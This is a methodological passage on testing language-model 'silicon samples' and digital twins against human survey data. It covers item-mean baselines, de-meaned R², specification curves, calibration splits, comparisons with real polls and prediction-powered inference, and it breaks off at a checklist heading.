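A persona can change a model's answers a great deal without changing its score. Suppose people's average climate worry is 3.4, and a model's average is 3.0 in the blank condition and 3.8 with a persona. The error is 0.4 both times, so comparing errors would show no persona effect, although the average answer rose by 0.8. PAS can also miss a large change, because once the evidence for an effect is overwhelming, doubling the effect hardly changes the score. A study should therefore report how far the persona moved the answers, as well as whether it brought them closer to people's.

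A persona also makes the prompt longer and gives the model more text to respond to, whatever the description says. An irrelevant persona can control for this. It should match the planned persona in length, format and instructions, but contain only facts with no known link to the topic, such as a favourite colour or a pet's name. Even trivial details can suggest a type of person (an interest in golf hints at age and income), so using several versions is better than using one.

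The following figures are invented and show how the comparison works for the climate question.

| Condition | Average answer | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 3.0 | |
| Role instruction | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Role and irrelevant persona | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Role and planned persona | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The third row shows that 0.3 of the 0.7-point difference also appears with a description that has nothing to do with climate, so only the remaining 0.4 depends on the planned persona's content. Without that row, the researcher would attribute all 0.7 points to the planned persona. The split can differ between models, so each model needs all four conditions, with the same set of wordings and repeated runs.

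A new study shouldn't adopt the published persona effects without checking them, because the models behind them are not the strongest of late 2026. Llama-2-13B dates from 2023, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano are small, inexpensive members of their model families. In the February report, Liu and colleagues found no advantage for "flagship" models over open ones, but the "flagship" models they tested were low-cost ones like these, so the result is little evidence about the companies' best models. Researchers can repeat the comparison inexpensively with the model they plan to use. Running all 12 experiments in one condition cost between $0.20 and $10.37, depending on the model.

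## Separating question averages from differences between people

In Taday Morocho and colleagues' survey test, a plain prompt matched people's answers about as often as a persona prompt did, mainly because many people shared the model's usual answer. A simulation can therefore look accurate about individuals without any information about them, as long as it gets each question's average roughly right.

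In the invented example below, three people rate from 0 to 10 how important family is and how interested they are in politics. Simulation A gives everyone the item mean, the average human answer to the question. Simulation B reproduces the differences between the people, but every answer is two points too low.

| | Family: person | Family: A | Family: B | Politics: person | Politics: A | Politics: B |
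|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 (+1) | 8 | 7 | 2 (−1) | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 8 (0) | 8 | 6 | 3 (0) | 3 | 1 |
| Clara | 7 (−1) | 8 | 5 | 4 (+1) | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Simulation A predicts identical answers for Anna, Ben and Clara, yet it misses by only 0.67 points on average, which counts as 93% accuracy on a 10-point scale. Its six answers also correlate at 0.95 with the real ones, because people rate family high and politics low. Simulation B is only 80% accurate, but it correctly shows that family matters more to Anna than to Clara, and politics less.

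Subtracting the item mean from an answer leaves the person's deviation, which the table gives in brackets. Ahn and colleagues build their main measure on these deviations. They subtract the human item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, pool all combinations of person and question, and square the correlation:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

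Simulation B scores 100%. Simulation A predicts a deviation of zero for everyone, so it explains none of the differences between people.

Because the measure squares the correlation, a simulation that got every difference backwards would also score 100%, so the sign of the correlation needs a separate check. A simulation whose predicted deviations were all half the right size would score 100% too. If simulation B were two points too low on family but two points too high on politics, its score would fall to 14%, although it would still rank the three people perfectly on both questions. Subtracting the simulation's own average for each question avoids this last problem, but in the main test by Ahn and colleagues it only raised the score from 4.44% to 5.70%.

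### A baseline that ignores the person

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, of which 52 were empirical studies that favoured using simulated participants. Of those studies, 35 checked only item means, 11 also compared the distributions of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported how well the item means alone would have predicted those answers. Under the review's strict rule, a study that predicted a single outcome per person counted as checking only item means. The review counted 16 critical papers separately, so these figures describe only the favourable literature.

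The researchers then calculated the missing baseline for four datasets. Two involve digital twins, which are simulated participants built from the records of particular people. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive skills and economic preferences. For the Megastudy, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' answers. The third dataset contains the GPT-3 answers from Argyle and colleagues' work on American elections, and the fourth, SocSci210, covers 210 social science experiments.

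| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
| US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

The item mean was more accurate than the simulation every time. The election survey had the highest de-meaned R², but nearly all of it came from two of its four questions. The simulation explained 21% of the differences in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

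The baseline shows how much accuracy is possible with no knowledge of the individual. If that is 77%, a simulation's 76% is no evidence that it can tell people apart. The baseline never uses the target person's answer, but it does use other people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not have. For this reason, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, leave such baselines out of their evaluation. This advantage would matter if the aim were to choose the better predictor, but not when the baseline is used to check whether a simulation can tell people apart.

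### What the persona contributes

The Megastudy is best suited to detecting a persona effect because Peng and colleagues ran the same model with different amounts of information about each person. The full persona contained all of a participant's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters. The correlation in the table was calculated across people for each of 164 outcomes, then averaged. The last column comes from Ahn and colleagues, who used 133 of the questions and the runs at temperature 0.

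| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation across people | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 | – |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full survey records | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.44% |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person barely improves accuracy over giving it 14 demographic facts. The other two columns show a clear gain, though from a very low level. (The empty persona scores slightly above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model can respond to those differences.) Accuracy can stay almost the same despite such a gain. On one question about feeling a lack of control, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

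To check that the 4.44% depended on the persona, Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among participants in the same study 10,000 times. Shuffling leaves the average and spread of the simulated answers unchanged and breaks only the link between each prediction and its person. The score fell to 0.002% on average and never exceeded 0.036%. Shuffling can also mix people who saw different versions of a question, but the empty persona's 0.10% suggests that this explains very little of the drop. The persona effect is therefore real but small, since 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21.

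Changing the model or the settings did not help. GPT-5 scored 2.19% with the full persona, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.81%. GPT-4.1 scored only 3.05% at its default temperature, probably because random draws add noise to each prediction. Averaging several runs per persona should recover most of that loss.

### How much anyone could predict

A score of 4% or 5% would be less disappointing if people's deviations were mostly random. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. With generalizability theory, they split the variance in deviations into three parts:

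- Person signal, 6.4%: a person's lasting tendency to answer higher or lower than others on most questions.
- Person-by-item signal, 54.8%: lasting deviations on particular questions, beyond that general tendency.
- Noise, 38.8%: whatever changed between the two occasions.

In the example with Anna, Ben and Clara, each person's deviations average zero across the two questions. If they gave the same answers again a month later, all the differences between them would be person-by-item signal.

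The two lasting parts add up to 61.2%, the most that any prediction could explain if the noise is unrelated to the prediction. The twins' 5.28% is about 9% of that maximum. A person's own earlier answer also explains less than the maximum, because it contains noise too. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.612, so predicting the later answer from the earlier one gives a de-meaned R² of about 37%, which may be a fairer target for a simulation.

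The Megastudy asked each question only once, so we don't know how much of the variance in its answers is stable. Even if only 30% were, the 4.44% would be just 15% of what a perfect simulation could predict.

The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. It recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about the participants' own support for various policies, but only 0.4 of 49.7 on the 29 questions unrelated to those policies. The persona includes party and ideology, which are obviously relevant to policy, but few of the 500 answers help predict how someone will react to a particular puzzle or bet. This agrees with Hu and Collier's finding that personas help most where the attributes predict the answers.

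#### Missing information or unused information

A persona may fail because the records behind it lack the relevant facts or because the model doesn't use them. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits the influence of any one predictor, to the same records. It reached a de-meaned R² of 9.00% in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language model's scores.

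The comparison favours the regression, which learned from other participants' answers how the records relate to each question. It might learn, for instance, that people with high anxiety scores tend to distrust hiring algorithms. The language model had to guess such links from its general knowledge. Still, the regression shows that the records hold enough information to reach 9%, so missing facts can't fully explain why the model reached only 4.44%. A more flexible method might find more information in the records.

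#### Fine-tuning

Simulated answers usually vary too little, and fine-tuning on human data is a popular remedy. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. For a typical Megastudy question, this widened the spread of the simulated answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the simulated differences between people matched the real ones less well, with de-meaned R² falling from 4.44% to 2.31%, and the error in the item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 0.52 points of person-by-item signal after light fine-tuning, down from 5.67.

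In the Lithuanian employee survey, too, a model could produce a realistic spread of answers without matching individual respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined one statement from their 20-run retest, "I don't like changes". One model's average was nearly right (1.99, compared with 2.07 for people), but it gave almost everyone the same answer. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points of the scale, and its answers varied slightly more between people than the real ones did. Across the 31 models, however, the correlation with respondents' actual answers averaged 0.05 and never exceeded 0.26. These figures are rough because they come from only 30 people and one statement.

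Fine-tuning seems to help mainly with questions from the training data. On SocSci210, one fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% for studies in its training data and 0.73% for new ones. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77% on the new ones.

### How the positive results fit in

Digital twins have a much better reputation than these figures suggest, largely because of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person. The participants answered the survey themselves and repeated it two weeks later. In the paper's first version, the simulated answers were 85% as accurate as the participants'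 own repeated answers.

The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added a baseline that predicts that everyone gives the most common answer to each question. The third column below divides each method's accuracy by the participants' own. The last column measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the participants' own consistency each method closes.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Relative to people's own | Progress from baseline |
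|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation, demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A prediction that ignores the person gets 75% on the scale that produced the 85% result. The same problem affects the original tests of *Twin-2K-500*, in which the twins reached about 88% of people's retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89%, while predicting each question's average answer reached 93%.

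But the interviews did more than reproduce averages. They closed half the gap between the baseline and the participants' own consistency, and adding survey answers brought this to two-thirds. Park and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with those of an empty persona. With the interview and survey answers, the simulation agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with the empty persona on 64%. With demographics alone, it agreed with the real person on 61% and with the empty persona on 75%. The Megastudy's twins were also closer to the empty persona than to the people they represented, despite their long personas.

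The most likely reason for the difference is how closely the persona matched the questions. The interviews covered family, work, politics and religion, which are also subjects of the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten more. The Megastudy asked about new situations, such as hiring by algorithm or sharing misinformation, to which a personality test is less relevant. Park and colleagues' advantage also disappeared in five economic games played for real money, which were further from the interview's subjects. The average error in these games was 0.27 to 0.29 for every type of persona, compared with 0.28 for the sample mean.

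A stronger model may have contributed too, though probably not much, since the first version of the study got its 85% with the older GPT-4o. (Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after the data collection and first analyses.)

Correlations can also seem to conflict when researchers calculate them in different directions. The correlation of 0.95 in the example with Anna, Ben and Clara was calculated across questions and people together, and knowing the question averages was enough to produce it. Peng and colleagues point out that the early Park results used correlations across questions within each person, which knowing the question averages also raises. In the revised study, simulations based on demographics correlated at 0.73 with people's profiles on five personality traits. Yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the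 same as the error from assigning everybody the sample's average profile.

The revised study also gives some reason to prefer a simulation to a statistical model when human answers are scarce. A decision-tree classifier that used demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6%, about the same as the best prompted simulation, but it needed 841 other people's answers to each question for training. With 100 people it reached 66.9%, and with 25 it did worse than always guessing the most common answer. For a new question on a familiar subject, researchers can run a simulation based on a good interview before anyone has answered. But the interview is expensive, since participants received $60 for it and the first round of surveys, so it pays off only if researchers can reuse it for many questions.

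### When the average is enough

Many studies need only averages, and a simulation can get those right without matching individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared digital twins with their human counterparts in 12 classic experiments. In the framing experiment, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for the twins, but within each condition, people's answers correlated with their twins' at 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

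The individual correlation matters when a researcher wants to use twins to recruit fewer human participants. Statistical methods can combine a small human sample with many predictions and correct the predictions' average error, but they gain precision only if the predictions track individual answers. With a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate can fall by at most a fraction ρ². If a study recruits only 90% of its planned sample, the twins would have to remove 10% of the variance to make up for the missing participants, which requires a correlation of at least √0.10, or about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached that level, and the median correlation was 0.028. When Wang and colleagues simulated this shortfall 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, the twins never made up the difference.

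### Testing a simulation of individuals

The test needs real answers from the people the personas are based on, which existing panel surveys can supply at little cost. Jia and colleagues used a Dutch panel, built each persona from one person's answers before 2023, and tested it on that person's later answers. The persona must leave out the target question and close variants.

The item-mean baseline comes first because it requires no model calls. For each question, the researcher divides the participants into five groups and predicts each group's answers using the average answer from the other four. If the options have no natural order, the researcher uses the most common answer instead. The researcher should score the simulation and the baseline on the same answers with the same accuracy measure and report both scores, because either one alone is not very informative.

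Next, the researcher runs an empty persona, which keeps the role instruction but removes the facts about the person. Comparing the full persona with the empty one is a fair measure of what those facts add because, unlike in a comparison with the item mean, both sides have the same access to human answers. A version with only demographics will show whether the longer description was worth collecting.

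In the shuffling test, the researcher randomly reassigns the existing predictions among people who saw the same version of the question, recalculates the score, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. If the real pairing does no better than most of the shuffled ones, the simulation has no detectable information about individuals. Shuffling only among people of the same age group, sex and party is also useful. If this doesn't lower the score, the score comes from demographics, even if the persona contains other details.

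Finally, the researcher calculates the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people, separately for each question, and reports the median and range of these correlations along with de-meaned R². Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero when a simulation gives everyone the same answer, because dropping the question would hide the worst failures. With 100 people, chance can produce a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, so results for single questions need several hundred people. Asking some participants again after a few weeks shows how consistent their own answers are, which gives a ceiling for judging the predictions. Without it, a correlation of 0.2 could mean a poor prediction of stable opinions or a good prediction of unstable ones.

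## Testing many configurations and checking them against people

A simulation can match people in one configuration and differ greatly from them in another that looks just as reasonable. Someone who tries twenty configurations and reports only the best will make the method seem more accurate than it is, even without meaning to. The same problem occurs in psychological research on people, where Joseph Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 that undisclosed choices about collecting and analysing data can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

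A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the researcher's choices. The researcher lists every defensible option for each choice, runs all the combinations and calculates the result for each one. Each combination is a "specification", which here means a full configuration, not just the role and persona. A graph shows the results from lowest to highest, with marks under each point for the options that produced it. If the points lie close together, the finding doesn't depend much on the choices. If they run from clearly negative to clearly positive, a result from any one configuration is nearly useless.

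Four choices with three options each give 81 configurations, and eight such choices give 6,561. If running them all is too expensive, a random selection made before anyone sees the results will still show most of the spread. The median of the curve depends on which configurations are included, so it isn't a best estimate. Adding five versions of the same model pulls the median towards that model's results, and adding a temperature that produces nonsense widens the curve.

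### 252 ways to simulate the same 85 people

Cummins used this method on 85 people who had completed two scales in a large psychology study. One scale measures belief in a just world, using six statements about whether people generally get what they deserve. On the other, people rate their gut feelings about African-Americans and European-Americans from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. Among the 85 people, the scores on the two scales correlated at 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45.

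The 252 configurations used nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3. Five of the models ran at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and the other four ran at low and high reasoning effort. The persona included either no demographics, just age and gender, or seven facts including income and politics. The model answered all eight questions at once, one scale at a time, or one question at a time. Each configuration produced a simulated counterpart for every person.

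| What the simulation should reproduce | Result across configurations | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of people, just-world scale | Correlation of −0.24 to 0.40 | 1 is a perfect ranking |
| Ranking of people, gut feelings | Correlation of −0.29 to 0.22 | 1 is a perfect ranking |
| Spread of scores, just-world scale | Average Wasserstein distance 0.19 | 0.05 between two halves of the human sample |
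| Spread of scores, gut feelings | Average Wasserstein distance 0.07 | 0.03 between two halves of the human sample |
| Correlation between the scales | −0.40 to 0.78 | 0.26 in people |

Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have concluded that people who believe in a just world strongly prefer European-Americans, that they prefer African-Americans, or that the belief is unrelated to racial preference. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with all the demographics and one question per call, and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

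Configurations that did well on one criterion didn't reliably do well on the others. Those that ranked people better on the just-world scale also came closer to its distribution of scores (r = −0.39 between ranking accuracy and distance from that distribution), but they tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales. How well a configuration matched the distribution on one scale hardly predicted how well it matched the other (r = 0.12). More demographic detail generally improved the rankings, although they remained poor.

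### How much of the spread is noise

Some of this variation is due to chance, because Cummins ran each configuration only once on 85 people. If all 232 usable configurations had the same true correlation, equal to the observed average of 0.21, the correlations measured in samples of this size would typically range from about −0.1 to 0.5. The observed range is about twice as wide.

Cummins also checked the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, where random sampling has almost no effect. Their correlations alone covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78, so sampling noise can't be the main explanation for the extremes. The extremes might instead come mainly from scores that barely vary. At temperature 0, some configurations gave every persona the same score, which is one reason only 31 of the 45 were usable. When nearly all personas have the same score, a few unusual ones can determine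 the correlation.

A more serious objection comes from comparing the people with each other. Cummins split the 85 people at random into two halves, 1,000 times, and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the silicon samples. By this standard, a typical configuration did about as well as another 42 people would have, and the best one predicted better than the human half in 89% of the splits.

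This mainly shows that 42 people are a weak benchmark. A fixed guess of 0.26, with no model at all, would beat the human half almost every time, because the correlations in the two halves usually fall on either side of it. The winning configuration was close to such a guess, since it used GPT-5-nano with no demographic information and so had no way to tell one person from another. With 850 people instead of 85, the error between human halves would fall to about 0.08, but simulating more participants wouldn't bring the configurations closer together.

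### Rerunning a well-known result

In a second study, Cummins revisited the third study in *Out of One, Many*, which tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the links between people's characteristics and political views. Argyle and colleagues gave the model all but one of a respondent's answers to an American election survey and had it predict the missing one. They repeated this for eleven items, including age, church attendance, party and presidential vote. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of items was associated, and correlated the values in the simulated data with those in the human data.

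Cummins ran the task on 500 respondents in 66 configurations, which varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt style and the amount of information. Thirteen gave no usable overall result, in some cases because the model refused to predict someone's gender, age or race. In the other 53, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The correlation for the original GPT-3 data was 0.72. Leaving out gender, age and race made all 66 configurations usable but widened the range to between 0.01 and 0.86.

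The top score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because it must have come from a configuration that returned complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 people. No configuration with at least 100 complete respondents scored above 0.78. The top scorer also reproduced the size of the associations less well than GPT-3 had, with an average error in Cramér's V of 0.09 compared with 0.05. None of the 53 configurations had an error below 0.08. Sample size may explain some of the gap, because Cramér's V tends to be too high in small samples.

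The best-performing settings were GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information. In the first study, the same model and temperature with full demographics did worse than about three-quarters of the configurations at reproducing the correlation between the scales. Success in one published study therefore doesn't justify copying its settings for a different question.

### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

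If no configuration works everywhere, a researcher can look for one that works for the study at hand. Cummins recommends splitting the human data into a calibration half and a confirmation half. The researcher uses the calibration half to choose the configuration that best meets a criterion fixed in advance, then uses the confirmation half only once, to test that configuration on people whose data did not influence the choice.

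Cummins tried this with one random split in each study.

| | Human result | Simulated result | Error or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, calibration | 0.165 | 0.169 | Error of 0.003 |
| Study 1, confirmation | 0.357 | −0.02 | Error of 0.381 |
| Study 2, calibration | – | – | Correlation of 0.877 |
| Study 2, confirmation | – | – | Correlation of 0.804 |

The error of 0.003 in Study 1 was not evidence of a good simulation. More than 200 configurations gave results between −0.40 and 0.78, about 0.005 apart on average, so one of them will be close to any target in that range. The target was also unreliable. The human correlation rose by 0.19 from one half to the other, while the simulated one fell by the same amount, and each shift accounts for half of the final error.

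Study 2 had 250 people in each half, compared with about 42 in Study 1, and Cummins considers this the likely reason for its better result. The criterion probably helped too, because it summarises dozens of associations, whose errors partly cancel out, while Study 1 depended on a single correlation. Agreement still fell from 0.877 in the calibration half to 0.804 in the other half. Some fall is normal, because the best calibration result is usually partly due to luck.

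Splitting the people shows only whether a configuration works for new people answering the same questions. To make a claim about new questions, a researcher has to hold back questions as well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Manning and Horton did this for economic games. They defined a complete set of possible games by varying features such as the number of players and the money at stake, then had people play a random sample of them. They used part of the sample to choose the prompts and the rest to estimate the prompts' accuracy. Because the sample was random, the estimate applies to the whole set, including games nobody played, even if the model had memorised some games in the set. It doesn't apply to games outside the set.

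### Tests against real polls

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published its own test of silicon samples, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave profile information to more than one AI model to create digital twins, then compared the twins' answers with high-quality opinion polls. The survey included questions on current topics and factual knowledge. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

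The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* describes two patterns behind this. The synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look almost universal. An accurate overall figure can hide the exaggerated differences. Suppose a public is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 70% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans support a policy. If the simulation gives 95% and 15%, overall support is 55% in both cases, but the simulated gap between the parties is 80 points instead of 30.

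Pew has an obvious stake in the question, since it only interviews real people, according to Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation. But academic studies have found similar problems. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that chat-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election study and reported big differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to wording. A simulation can produce any number of members of a small group, which is why researchers often name subgroup analysis as a strength of silicon samples, but the extra members don't help if the model's picture of the group is wrong.

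Elections are a stricter test because nobody can adjust a simulation to fit a result that doesn't exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, and same-day polling averages missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives large errors extra weight. With so few races, some of that gap could be luck. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the company tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll recovered overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else and within subgroups.

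Adding personal detail to the prompt doesn't guarantee a more accurate simulated poll. The survey platform Prolific surveyed 996 Americans and simulated them with increasingly detailed personas. Simulating individuals with demographic personas produced three times as much error in the answer distributions as asking the model for the overall result, according to the trade publication Research Live. Verasight and Prolific both earn money from surveys of real people, so their conclusions about a competing product need more scrutiny than their raw comparisons.

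### Evidence that simulations predict experiments

The results look much better when the task is predicting the effect of an experimental treatment. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

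Recall can't easily explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. Open models also did well. Gui and Toubia cite a correlation of 0.85 from an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which covers a slightly different set of 476 effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, finds the predictions surprisingly good but urges care in interpreting a system that predicts human responses.

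A model can simulate polls poorly and still predict experiments well. If its simulated respondents are too worried about the climate by the same amount in both conditions, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one condition's average from the other's. A correlation across hundreds of effects can also be high if the predictions separate the kinds of treatment that work well from those that hardly work, even if the size of each predicted effect is wrong. Because GPT-4 overestimated the effects, anyone who used its predictions to choose a sample size would probably recruit too few people.

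Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Comparing many treatments is closer to the choice most practitioners face, since people running a campaign usually know that a message can have some effect and want to find the best of ten similar ones.

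Fine-tuning may raise accuracy further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses. On studies left out of training, the models' predictions became 36% more closely aligned with the distributions of human answers. The very low scores that Ahn and colleagues reported on the same dataset were for predicting differences between individuals, not distributions.

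In a study that Hullman and colleagues discuss, Cui and colleagues found that models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 psychology and management experiments. But the models also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose a researcher uses a model with both of these rates to screen 100 ideas, 20 of which work. 16 of the 20 good ideas would pass, and so would 66 of the 80 bad ones. About 20% of the ideas that passed would work, the same share as before the screening. The two figures are maximums and may come from different models, so an actual screen could do better, but the researcher can't tell whether it does without knowing its false-positive rate.

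### Exploring and drawing conclusions

Hullman and colleagues separate uses of simulation by what happens if the simulation is wrong. In exploratory work, a researcher simulates many possible studies and runs the promising ones on people. A mistake wastes time and money or causes the researcher to miss a good idea, but the human study prevents a false conclusion. Simulated participants can also help find confusing instructions or faulty branching in a questionnaire before any person sees it.

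Exploration works best for large effects. In four example experiments by Manning and colleagues, simulations got the direction of the effect right for 10 of 12 causal links, and both mistakes involved smaller effects. Much of social science studies small effects, where a slight bias in the model can outweigh the effect. A large simulated sample makes this worse by giving the bias a very small p-value.

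Confirmatory work uses the data to support a claim about people. Many researchers validate a simulation on one set of tasks, then treat its answers to related questions as if people had given them. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic and argue that it can't provide the guarantees researchers expect from confirmatory evidence. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues, who set two conditions for replacing human answers with a model's. The model's training data must not contain the scenarios under study or any related ones the researcher wants to generalise to, and the model's errors must not change the quantity of interest.

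Even a highly accurate simulation can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both donate $20 on average, and a simulation predicts $21 for Democrats and $19 for Republicans. Its average error is zero and it is only 5% off for each group, but it shows a $2 party difference that doesn't exist. In simulations by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate gave estimates with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers can only be sure of ruling out such errors by collecting human answers, which they could then use directly.

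### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Statistical calibration does this by combining a small human sample with a large simulated one. Despite the similar name, it does not mean choosing a configuration on a calibration half. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference. For an average, the formula is

corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for the larger sample)

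Suppose 500 people have an average climate worry of 3.4. Their simulated counterparts average 3.9, and 10,000 other simulated participants, with profiles drawn from the same population, average 4.0. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 3.4 − (3.9 − 4.0) = 3.5. The simulation is half a point too high, but this error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. The remaining difference of 0.1 is a hint that the 500 people happen to be slightly less worried than the population they came from.

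The factor λ controls the weight given to that hint. At 0, the simulation has no effect and the result is just the human average. The researcher sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to 0 if the simulated answers hardly track the real ones. In large samples, the result is therefore at least as precise as an estimate from the human data alone, and the simulation adds no bias however inaccurate it is.

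Suppose people's answers correlate at ρ with those of their simulated counterparts. With unlimited simulated participants and the best λ, n people then provide as much information about the average as n / (1 − ρ²) people would without the simulation.

| Correlation ρ | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,010 |
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 |

In practice, simulated answers have increased the effective sample size by only a small amount. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. For a simple average, that gain would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% in two social surveys with 100 human answers. A gain of 13% could save a lot of money in a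 survey of 10,000 people, but in a survey of 100 it saves about a dozen interviews and requires a complicated analysis.

Other methods use the human sample differently. Design-based supervised learning starts with the simulated average and subtracts the average error measured in a random human subsample. For a simple average, this is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Plug-in correction uses the human sample to model how the error depends on characteristics such as age or party, then adjusts every simulated answer. It depends on an accurate error model, which is hard to build with few people. For experiments, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such methods improve precision, including one that tunes the correction separately for each condition. It also provides software for dividing a budget between people and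 simulations.

The guarantees depend on conditions a researcher can easily break. The configuration must be the same for both simulated groups, and their profiles must come from the same population, or the researcher must reweight them. The human answers used for the correction must not have been used to train the model or, by the same logic, to choose the configuration. A researcher who wants to use human answers both to choose a configuration and to correct its results needs separate groups of people. The correction also can't make an unrepresentative human sample representative. If the 500 people are all students, a large simulated sample of students will only make the estimate for students more precise.

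### A checklist for reporting or judging a study

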